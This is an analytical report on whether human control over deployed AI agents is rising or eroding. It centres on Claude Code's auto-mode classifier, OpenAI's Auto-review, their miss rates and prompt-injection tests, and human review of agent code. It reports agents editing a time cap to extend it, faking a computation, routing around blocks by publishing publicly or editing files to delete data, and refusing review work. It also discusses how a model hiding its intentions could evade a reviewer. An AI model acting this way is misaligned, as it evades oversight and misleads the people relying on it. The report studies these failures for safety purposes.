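# Human Control over Deployed AI Systems: Is It Rising or Eroding?

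## What it means to control a deployed AI system

Control over an AI system is the ability to make it behave as one wants, and to adjust or stop it when it doesn't. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI, gives a similar definition. Deployment means using the system for real tasks, rather than training or testing it.

Human control has become a more pressing subject because of AI agents, which are AI systems that can use tools to take actions. A chatbot produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) points out that an agent's output can itself change a database, edit a company's code, send a message or move a piece of laboratory equipment. Whether people control such systems more or less than they used to is hard to answer in one word, partly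 because several different people might be controlling them.

### Who holds control

The developer is the company that trains the model and decides how others may use it. The operator is the organisation or person that puts the system to work, such as a bank with a customer-service agent, an army or a taxi company. A developer that uses its own model to write its own software is also an operator. The user gives the system its tasks or works alongside it, and is often the operator's employee or customer. Affected outsiders, such as a pedestrian in front of a driverless car, bear consequences without having asked the system for anything. Zhu and Cai separate these outsiders from everyone who delegates work to an agent, because outsiders need their own ways to get notice, object and obtain a remedy.

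The same words have other meanings elsewhere. In the EU's AI Act, the developer is roughly the "provider" and the operator roughly the "deployer". The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines "operator" to include both, along with importers and distributors. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists OpenAI, developers and users separately, so a "developer" there is a customer who builds on OpenAI's models. Anthropic asks its Claude models to give weight to instructions from Anthropic, operators and users. It also asks them to weigh third parties' interests, but not their instructions.

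One of these parties can gain control while another loses it. Suppose forty billing clerks at a hospital use an agent that issues refunds only after a clerk approves each one. The hospital then removes the approval step, and its IT department instead sets central rules (such as no refund above $200), logs everything and installs a switch that stops every agent at once. The hospital, as operator, now has more control because it can see all the refunds and halt them immediately, while each clerk has less because refunds she never saw go out under her name. The developer's control hasn't changed, and a patient who receives the wrong amount had no control before the change either.

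Blame doesn't necessarily shift when control does. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study of agents in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) warn that users can become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures that others helped cause.

### Four points at which control can act

The first opportunity to control an agent comes before it starts. An agent with no access to the payment system can't misspend money, however badly it misreads its task. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) separates an agent's affordances (what it can reach) from its permissions (what it may do there), and recommends restricting both to what the task needs. Such limits only work if the agent can't change them. In 2024, the company Sakana AI capped how long each experiment could run when it tested a system for automating research. Passi and Singh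 recount that when experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the cap instead of making the experiments faster, as it should have.

The next form of control is approval, in which the agent proposes an action and a person allows or refuses it. This is the strict meaning of "human in the loop", though people also use the phrase for many other arrangements. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to three separate traditions. In aviation the human was there to prevent harm, in autonomous weapons to authorise the use of force, and in machine learning to supply feedback for training. Under the test proposed in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), a person is in the loop if the process can't produce its decision without that person's contribution. A manager who could in theory override an algorithm's hiring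 recommendation fails this test if the hiring goes ahead without her.

Baum and Laux distinguish a person in the loop, whom they call a gate, from a person "on the loop", whom they call a switch. The switch can redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. An older scale of automation places these two arrangements at adjacent levels. At the first, the computer acts only if a person approves, and at the second, it acts unless a person vetoes in time. If the person doesn't respond, the computer therefore acts only under the second arrangement.

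Approval gates give strong control but are slow, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval turning into rubber-stamping as the volume rises. It also says that approving every action is impossible for an agent on a long task. That seems too strong, since an operator can always make the agent wait, but an agent that waits hundreds of times a day loses most of its usefulness. The paper suggests choosing the type of control according to the stakes, with approval required for actions above a certain value and monitoring for the rest.

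People can control an agent by monitoring it while it works and interrupting it when necessary. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a repeating cycle in which overseers watch, assess the risk, decide and intervene, and pass a problem up from the operator to the developer when they can't fix it themselves. Monitoring is the difficult part, because overseers need a signal that separates a bad action from an unusual one while there is still time to act. Passi and Singh observe that a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it.

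The last stage of control is review, reversal or shutdown after the action. Review can improve the agent's next decision, and reversal can sometimes repair the previous one. Baum and Laux classify control as live rather than delayed if a person can step in before the decision takes effect, no matter how many hours pass. If the hospital held all refunds overnight and a clerk checked them in the morning, that would count as live control.

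Review is also more work than it sounds. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents answered a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, and an auditor would have to read them all to know how the agents reached their answer. Checking only the answer is quicker but can mislead. In the biology laboratory, an agent had to average the walking speeds of a group of fruit flies. It used one fly to represent the group, and by luck the result fell within the permitted error. Only someone who read the record of its steps could see that it hadn't done the task.

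A single machine can call for several of these arrangements. Baum and Laux imagine a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes by itself in an emergency. The braking happens too quickly for a driver to intervene, but a person can adjust beforehand how sensitive the brakes are. As agents get faster, more of their work becomes too quick for people to correct as it happens, and Baum and Laux suggest that limits set in advance may still be workable in those cases.

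### Five quantities

Monitoring coverage is the share of a system's activity that a person or automatic monitor examines. A company can have complete automatic coverage and very little human coverage, so it matters whether people or automatic monitors examine the activity. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), people at the leading AI developers review only a small subset of what agents do, usually after other AI agents have reviewed it.

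The catch rate is the share of harmful or unauthorised actions that a reviewer or monitor detects or blocks. It means little unless readers know the denominator. For example, a monitor that examines a random fifth of all actions and catches 90% of the harmful ones it examines misses 82% of all harmful actions.

Delay before detection is the time between an action and the moment a person or monitor detects that it was harmful. The ability to stop or reverse covers two abilities, and an operator may have one without the other. For example, an operator may be able to halt an agent instantly but have no way to recall the emails it has sent. The damage one action can do depends mostly on what the agent can access. An agent that can only read a file may leak it, while one with an administrator's password can delete the company's records.

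These quantities can change independently, and the one that makes control look strongest can improve while control overall gets worse. For example, a hypothetical company might use an agent to handle customer accounts.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per week | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Share of actions that are harmful | 1% | 0.5% |
| Harmful actions per week | 10 | 100 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 95% |
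| Harmful actions missed | 2 | 5 |
| Damage per missed action | $500 | $500 |
| Total damage per week | $1,000 | $2,500 |

Weekly damage still rises by a factor of two and a half, even though the agent makes mistakes half as often and the monitor catches far more of them. Weekly damage is the number of actions multiplied by the share that are harmful, the share of those that the monitor misses, and the damage each one does. The agent now takes so many more actions that the number of harmful ones has grown tenfold. To keep weekly damage constant, the share missed would have to fall tenfold too, from 20% to 2%, so the monitor would have to catch 98% of harmful actions.

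The company could fairly reply that damage per action has dropped from a dollar to 12.5 cents. Both figures are correct, but damage per action helps determine whether the agent is worth using, while total damage measures the harm to customers.

The table also assumes that catching a harmful action prevents the harm. If the monitor checks logs after the fact, and 20 of the 95 actions it catches each week cannot be undone, then 25 harmful actions are not reversed and the weekly damage is $12,500, even though the catch rate is still 95%.

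### Weak oversight and loss of control

Most failures of control are failures of oversight, the work that people or automatic checks do to see, judge, stop or correct what a system does. Someone could have stopped the agent but didn't look, didn't understand what they saw, or looked too late. For example, if an agent deletes a customer database because an employee clicked "allow" without reading, the data may be lost permanently, but the employee can still switch the agent off that afternoon and take away its password.

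Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's effective control, with no clear way to regain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and distinguishes these from the unintended behaviour of present-day systems. The test is therefore whether people can still stop the system, including whether they know there is something to stop, and not whether the damage is permanent.

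Others define loss of control differently. Stix and colleagues found no agreed definition, and sort scenarios by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt. Their categories are "deviation", which is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control, and "strict" loss of control, which ends in human extinction. They also quote a bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal under which behaving contrary to instructions can count as loss of control. That definition would cover nearly every agent that has ever misread a request. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) ask whether the operator can still prevent, constrain or revert unwanted outcomes, and assign warning levels based on the answer.

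*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines control as lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. The prediction criterion is awkward because developers already can't fully predict what behaviour their training will produce. Whether anyone can recover control seems a more useful test, since it separates a temporary loss from a lasting one.

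Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of properties that could let an AI system resist human control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and judged the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible". That grade describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of losing control. It covers only systems available up to mid-2025, which are much less capable than today's best.

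Their review leaves out another route, in which no system resists anyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it passive loss of control, where people come to rely on AI so widely that their own control erodes. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes control being lost through drift and dependency, without any single identifiable event, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control without an AI gaining it. In the hospital example, suppose that after some years no clerk remembers how to issue a refund by hand. The switch still works, but pressing it would stop the hospital's billing, so nobody will press it. Weak oversight can become loss of control in this way, and the boundary between them is less sharp in practice than in a definition.

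### What rules and company figures can prove

A law that requires oversight is evidence of what legislators wanted. The best-known rule of this kind, in the EU's AI Act, requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). This design requirement doesn't show what share of actions an overseer examines or how many harmful ones she catches. It also applies only from 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

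Compliance wouldn't establish that a person controls the system either. Baum and Laux argue that someone who clicks "approve" on everything is not an overseer, even though no decision goes through without her. They say an overseer must be prepared and positioned to reduce the risk substantially, but they concede that there is no ground truth for what counts as safe enough. Mitchell and colleagues add that oversight falls almost entirely on users, who mostly lack the means to do it. According to Passi and Singh, users would need to understand the system, see what it is doing, have real control over it, and be able to intervene in time. Developers tend to give users the chance to intervene but too little knowledge of the system or view of its actions, because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done.

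Checking whether oversight works requires records of what agents did, and the companies that build and run the agents hold those records. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that policymakers have little access to information about how companies test and monitor their systems, and that developers differ widely in how much they share. The public record therefore consists largely of figures that companies chose to publish about themselves. Zhu and Cai accept such figures as good evidence that a feature exists, of how it is meant to work, and of which failures the company admits. But the figures usually lack independent replication and a complete count of the relevant cases. If a company reports only that it blocked forty harmful actions, readers can't tell how many it missed. Similarly, a figure for how often users approve an agent's requests doesn't show how many users read what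 they were approving.

Outside researchers can't easily fill the gap. Of the 19 studies that Uuk and colleagues assessed, none rated highly on whether its findings would apply to real deployment. Company figures come from real deployment, but companies have a stake in the results. Laboratory studies tend to be more independent but less representative of real use. A company's admission of failure is more credible than its claim of success because it has little reason to invent a failure, but it can only admit the failures it noticed.

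## Coding agents: from user approval to automatic checks

A coding agent reads and edits a software project's files, runs commands on the programmer's computer, and may take dozens of steps before it reports back. Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, showed an approval prompt before most of those steps unless the user had changed the settings. New sessions now start in auto mode by default, and a second AI model allows or blocks actions in the user's place. Anthropic says this model catches more dangerous commands than people did. The evidence is fairly good for obviously dangerous commands but much weaker for ambiguous ones, and most of it comes from Anthropic.

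### How users supervised Claude Code before the change

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) drew on two sets of data. Claude Code sessions showed pieces of work from start to finish, including when the user stepped in. A random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command) came from the public interface on which customers build their own agents. That sample covers many more kinds of work, but the researchers couldn't link the calls into sessions. Privacy constraints also kept them from reading the data themselves, so Claude classified it.

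Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approval about 20% of the time, while those with 750 sessions used it over 40% of the time. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

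Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step and have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the reasons for interrupting weaken it as evidence of control. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the five most common reasons was specifically to stop something harmful. Experienced users may also bring harder tasks, which need more input regardless of any concern about harm.

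The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and the change was in the longest turns. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, then fell somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic suggests that it fell because the user base doubled, which changed the mix of sessions, and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* later found that the longest 0.1% of runs lasted more than an hour and that over 80% of long turns had little supervision.

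Users can intervene less simply because the agent makes fewer mistakes. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

In the wider sample, about 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, looked irreversible. The 73% is an upper bound, because hand checks showed that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. It also includes looser forms of involvement than a person approving each action. Human involvement was lower on complex tasks (67% of tool calls) than on the simplest ones (87%).

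### What an approval was worth

Users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts in March and 97% by August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Yet they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude submitted before starting work. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people approve permission prompts by reflex.

The approval rate can't establish that by itself. If 98 of 100 prompts concern harmless commands, a careful user will approve 98 of them. OpenAI's automatic reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, approved 99.1% of the requests it received, a rate that fatigue can't explain, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. The figure for plans is also hard to compare, since a user may reject a safe plan because she prefers a different design.

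Users' settings are better evidence. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python. The second kind of rule is almost as broad as the first, because a Python command can delete a directory or upload a password file as easily as a shell command can. The share of users with such rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

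Trębacz and colleagues saw the same habit inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users had pre-approved every command beginning with "python". One configuration file pre-approved a command that launches Codex with its safety checks off. Many users therefore no longer saw each command before it ran, even under manual approval, so a fair test of auto mode has to compare it with manual approval as people actually use it.

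### How auto mode decides

Each action passes through up to three filters, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described in March. The first allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, and actions that match a narrow rule the user has set. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as blanket permission for Python, while it is on. The second filter allows edits to files inside the project, on the grounds that the user can review and undo them through version control. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer, goes to the classifier, a separate AI model that judges whether the user authorised the action.

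The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast yes-or-no check that errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the action again and reasons before deciding. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. The second stage cut this to 0.4%, but it also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted.

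By design, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages the agent has read. The agent therefore can't persuade the classifier to approve a command. The restriction also keeps out prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in a document so that the agent will follow them. But the missing context can make a command harder to judge. If a user asks Claude to cancel "my job" and Claude tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether Claude found that ID through a proper search or guessed it.

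When the classifier blocks something, Claude receives the reason and looks for another way to do the task. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do. A user can lift many blocks in the conversation, but must name both the action and what makes it dangerous. According to Anthropic's documentation from late November, "you can force-push" isn't enough to let Claude overwrite a branch's history, because it doesn't say which branch.

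After three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on. In March, Claude Code ended unattended runs that reached either limit. By late November, it let them continue, although the blocked actions still didn't run.

The rules have become looser in some ways and stricter in others since launch. In March the default rules blocked pushing code directly to a project's main branch because it skips review, but by late November they allowed it. Anthropic has also added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code now checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier.

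According to the November documentation, auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, so users lose some chances to correct a misunderstanding. This is hard to reconcile with the February study, in which Anthropic called it an important kind of oversight when an agent stops to ask a question. The study found that Claude stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it, and that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

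### Paid testers against the classifier

Anthropic's main evidence is an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring.

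People blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). People also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

Auto mode allowed only six commands that a person blocked. Requiring approval from both the person and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, a very small gain for a prompt at every step. Another 110 commands got past both.

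The gap is so large that ordinary flaws in the study are unlikely to reverse it for this kind of command, but its size may not carry over to real work. The testers weren't in their own codebases and had nothing to lose if a database disappeared. A programmer with access to live customer records might read more carefully. The dangerous commands were also obvious, which should favour a classifier with a written list of things to block. Anthropic built the classifier, ran the comparison and benefits from the result. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, accepts in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that auto mode is better than constant approval requests. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results.

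The testers missed 910 dangerous commands, about 7.8 times as many as the 116 that auto mode missed. Auto mode would lose this advantage if agents attempted about 7.8 times as many dangerous actions under it as under manual approval.

Anthropic says that auto mode users on business plans produce about 25% more proposed code changes. A similar rise in dangerous attempts would be far too small to reach the break-even. But an agent that doesn't wait for approvals can also run when nobody is at the desk. The self-driving company Nuro, for example, already uses auto mode for research agents that work overnight. In a study of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic found that people use Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week. If dangerous attempts rise in proportion to running time, one agent would have to run for 157 of the week's 168 hours to reach the break-even. Eight agents working side by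 side for the usual 20 hours would also reach it. Most users are probably far below that level.

The break-even also depends on who was approving commands before. It would be about 8.6 if auto mode replaced testers who had already answered 50 prompts, and about 4.5 if it replaced a careful reviewer who catches half of the dangerous commands. If it replaced a reviewer as good as auto mode, any increase would make things worse.

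### When the request is ambiguous

The 17% miss rate that Anthropic published in March comes from 52 real actions that went further than the user wanted, which employees had either refused or flagged afterwards. These cases were harder than those in the tester experiment, and with so few of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the branch's history.

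Independent researchers Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) have since tested this weakness in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They gave Claude Code 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs or clearing out old files, in which the goal was clear but its limits weren't. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because the classifier never examines edits to files inside the project, which made up 93 of the 253 actions that changed something. When the usual command for deleting something wasn't available, agents often edited the underlying files and got the same result. Among the 160 actions it did examine, the classifier missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

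Ji and colleagues say that the 81% and 17% figures don't contradict each other because they reflect different work. That seems right, although they describe the 17% as a rate on production traffic when it comes from the 52 selected cases.

For *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks in November on newer versions of three products. Claude Code's check missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%). The check in OpenAI's Codex missed 78 of 84 (93%), and the one in Qwen Code, from a Chinese developer, missed 28 of 35 (80%). Claude Code's check blocked 46% of out-of-scope actions and 37% of in-scope ones, a difference that could easily be chance with so few cases.

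The classifiers lacked information that only the user had. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. Under the answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't include that limit, and the agent deletes a colleague's. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. A stronger model would not have this information either. When Yang and colleagues used a more capable Claude model for the check, misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but the model refused to judge any of the 197 cases that reached its second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

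Stating the limits worked much better. After the researchers added one sentence about whose files and which environment the task covered, Claude Code's check missed 8% of the same out-of-scope actions, Qwen Code's 20%, and Codex's 20% to 26%. False blocks also fell. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with that sentence included, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. Giving the agent a limit before it started was therefore more effective than checking each action. However, the researchers took their sentences from the answer key. Real users would have to think of the restrictions themselves, and they often found out that they needed one when they saw the approval prompt.

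The next table shows how much the break-even depends on the kind of action. Every row assumes that people would miss 86.4% of dangerous actions, the rate among the paid testers.

| Test of auto mode | Actions | Missed | Break-even increase in attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August | Clearly dangerous commands | 11% | 7.8 times |
| Anthropic, March | Real actions beyond the user's request | 17% | 5.1 times |
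| Yang and colleagues, November | Ambiguous tasks, newer version | 54% | 1.6 times |
| Ji and colleagues, April | Ambiguous tasks, including file edits | 81% | 1.1 times |

On ambiguous tasks, that assumption probably underestimates people who read their prompts, because they know whose files they meant. If they missed half of the out-of-scope actions, the version of auto mode that Yang and colleagues tested would do slightly worse than they do, even if attempts at such actions didn't increase. Settling this would require testing human approvers, which Yang and colleagues didn't do.

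Commands can also have harmful side effects that aren't apparent from the request or the command itself. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who asked Claude Code to deploy a project by running a particular tool. Auto mode allowed the command because it was exactly what the user had asked for, and the tool overwrote the project's source code. In a second case, a requested database update also deleted three tables. A person reading an approval prompt would have been no better able to see these side effects than auto mode was. The paper proposes running each command in a sealed copy of the system first and giving the approver a short report of what changed. This raised the cost per task from 1.7 to 1.9 cents, and the typical approval took about as long as before.

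### Attacks and real use

Anthropic also commissioned Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, to test the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

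In a separate evaluation, the testing company Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automatic reviewer. The results are weaker evidence for auto mode than they seem, because nearly all of the resistance came from the models themselves. With no checks at all, the success rate against the newest Claude models was only 0.09%. The attackers had also developed their scenarios against an older Claude model, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer before Anthropic published the results. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an attack in which a project's own instructions tell the agent to fetch its test files with a program that secretly steals data.

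The comparison closest to real use covers May and June 2026. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only sessions from account holders who had agreed to let the company use their data. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting records from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

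These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs across all sessions. If Anthropic's systems flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, the rate of serious harm per session would be the same in both. Anthropic's article doesn't give the flagging rates or the number of sessions. Also, before August, people chose whether to use auto mode, so those who did may have differed from other users in skill or type of work. The result is consistent with the tester experiment, but would be weak evidence on its own.

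### Who the new default moved

Anthropic introduced auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for its Team plan (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). At that point, it still recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. In early June, Anthropic offered auto mode as an option to customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and on 10 July it became generally available. It became the default for individual and Team subscribers on 14 August (Hall, *PSA*, 2026).

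The default has kept spreading. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would extend beyond Claude Code the following week and become the default in most Claude apps on those plans. On 4 November, according to Anthropic's change log, the setup assistant for customers who build their own agents began giving new agents an automatic permission policy unless the customer opts out. By late November, the current version of Claude Code started interactive terminal and code-editor sessions in auto mode on every plan and through every cloud provider. Manual mode is still the default for organisations that have applied Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law, and for runs with no user present and no permission setting. Any user can switch back, and administrators can turn auto mode off for a whole organisation.

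In March, Anthropic recommended auto mode for people who would otherwise run Claude Code with no checks. It called switching to auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approved every action. But the new default mainly affects people who never changed the old one, and who were therefore still getting prompts. Someone who launches Claude Code in bypass mode stays in it, and someone who has set bypass mode as their default is asked at most once about switching. The August figures predate the new default, so they can't show whether fewer sessions now start in bypass mode.

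Auto mode tightens control for the many users whose broad rules already let most commands through, because it suspends those rules and checks the commands. It probably also tightens control for people who clicked "allow" without reading. But a careful user loses the chance to catch an action that is harmless in general but wrong for her project. An automatic check now examines more of the shell commands, while nobody now approves edits inside a project beforehand. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

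Anthropic, the developer, most clearly gains control. It writes the default rules about what to block, runs the check on its own servers in a growing share of sessions, and can switch auto mode off remotely. Operators also gain some control, because a company can add actions that the classifier must always block, even if an employee asks for them.

### How OpenAI's automatic reviewer differs

OpenAI released its equivalent, Auto-review, in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit the project's files and run local commands but can't reach the network. Auto-review runs only when Codex requests permission to do something outside the sandbox. According to OpenAI's documentation, a separate agent then decides in place of the user, and if it refuses, Codex must find a safer approach or stop and ask the user.

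Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found another way in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Under manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted someone, and OpenAI estimates that interruptions fell roughly 200-fold overall. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has adopted a similar design. It reports that its classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it examines and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. We can't tell from these figures which reviewer is stricter without knowing how many of the actions were dangerous.

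OpenAI's figures for catching dangerous actions come from artificial cases. The reviewer refused 90.3% of actions in which the agent went too far, such as sending data where it shouldn't or weakening security settings. That is close to auto mode's 89% in the tester experiment, but the two companies used different actions, and OpenAI's post has no comparison with human approvers. On the ambiguous tasks that Yang and colleagues used, Codex's reviewer did much worse than Claude Code's. One reason is that Codex's reviewer sometimes approved actions it had rated as poorly authorised but only medium risk. In one run, after Yang and colleagues had stated the limits of each task, it approved 16 of 30 such actions, usually on the grounds that the damage would be small or reversible.

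The sandbox gives OpenAI's design a firmer outer limit, since an action inside it can't reach the network even if the agent badly misreads its task. But actions inside the sandbox run without review, so the reviewer examined only about 7% of the actions in OpenAI's example. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could act inside the sandbox unreviewed, or could write a request that looks harmless. They say the reviewer shouldn't count as protection against such a model, and that catching one would take other kinds of monitoring.

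## How well people catch an AI agent's mistakes

Anthropic's paid testers, who let most of the dangerous commands through, judged one command at a time. People who review an agent's finished work can read it, run it and question the agent about it, but in a recent laboratory study they still missed about six in ten of the mistakes that automatic checks hadn't flagged.

### Hidden defects in working code

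In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people use a coding agent on six short Python tasks. Most participants rated themselves as intermediate programmers. In each task, the agent wrote one function, such as one that totals what each club member owes. Participants could hand the code over only after it passed automatic checks, and the researchers told them the checks covered only basic functionality.

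The researchers controlled what the agent first produced. Its output was correct in two of the six tasks, and in two others it had a fault that made the checks fail. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which broke a requirement of the task but passed the checks. In the billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants readily found the faults that made the checks fail, but they fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%).

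Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three things people often call oversight. Perceived oversight is how well someone thinks they checked. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did, such as reading the code or running a test. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect. Perceived and behavioural oversight were high even when effective oversight failed. Participants went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect.

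| How far the participant got | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Over half of the misses came from general checking. A test reveals a defect only if the faulty code and the correct code would give different results. Rerunning the supplied billing example or adding a cancelled charge would give the same result with either version. A charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the defect, because the balance should be zero but the faulty code leaves it at the full amount. But a person has to think about refunds to come up with that test. Some participants asked the agent to check its own code or write the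 tests, which left the choice of what to check to the system that had made the mistake.

This also explains why reviewers' confidence was a poor warning of misses. Plausible code and passing tests look the same whether or not the code has a hidden defect, so a person who hasn't thought of refunds has no reason to feel unsure. Ordering a second review whenever the first reviewer's confidence was 3 or lower would have picked up only 9 of the 43 misses. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more useful, but mainly for comparing one person's work on different tasks.

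Programming skill helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

The 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Nine of 12 people fixed the billing defect, but only one of 12 fixed a scheduling defect that merged back-to-back classes into one. It's also hard to say whether people would do better or worse at work. Some participants said they would have checked more carefully if the stakes had been higher. But the functions were short enough to read in full, and two-thirds of the agent's answers were wrong, which gave participants much more reason to check than a programmer has when the agent is nearly always right.

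### How experienced programmers review agents

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 programmers who regularly used coding agents to learn what they did in their own jobs. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The researchers did not watch the participants work, so the study relies on what they said about their habits. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when the participants mostly gave agents small tasks.

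The programmers did much of their work before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, and revised a plan with it. Some wrote the hardest part of the code themselves to show the agent what they wanted. They rarely watched the agent while it ran. One participant had found that an agent that went off course didn't recover when corrected, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. Leaving an agent unwatched is fairly safe when a task is small, but less so when the agent works for hours.

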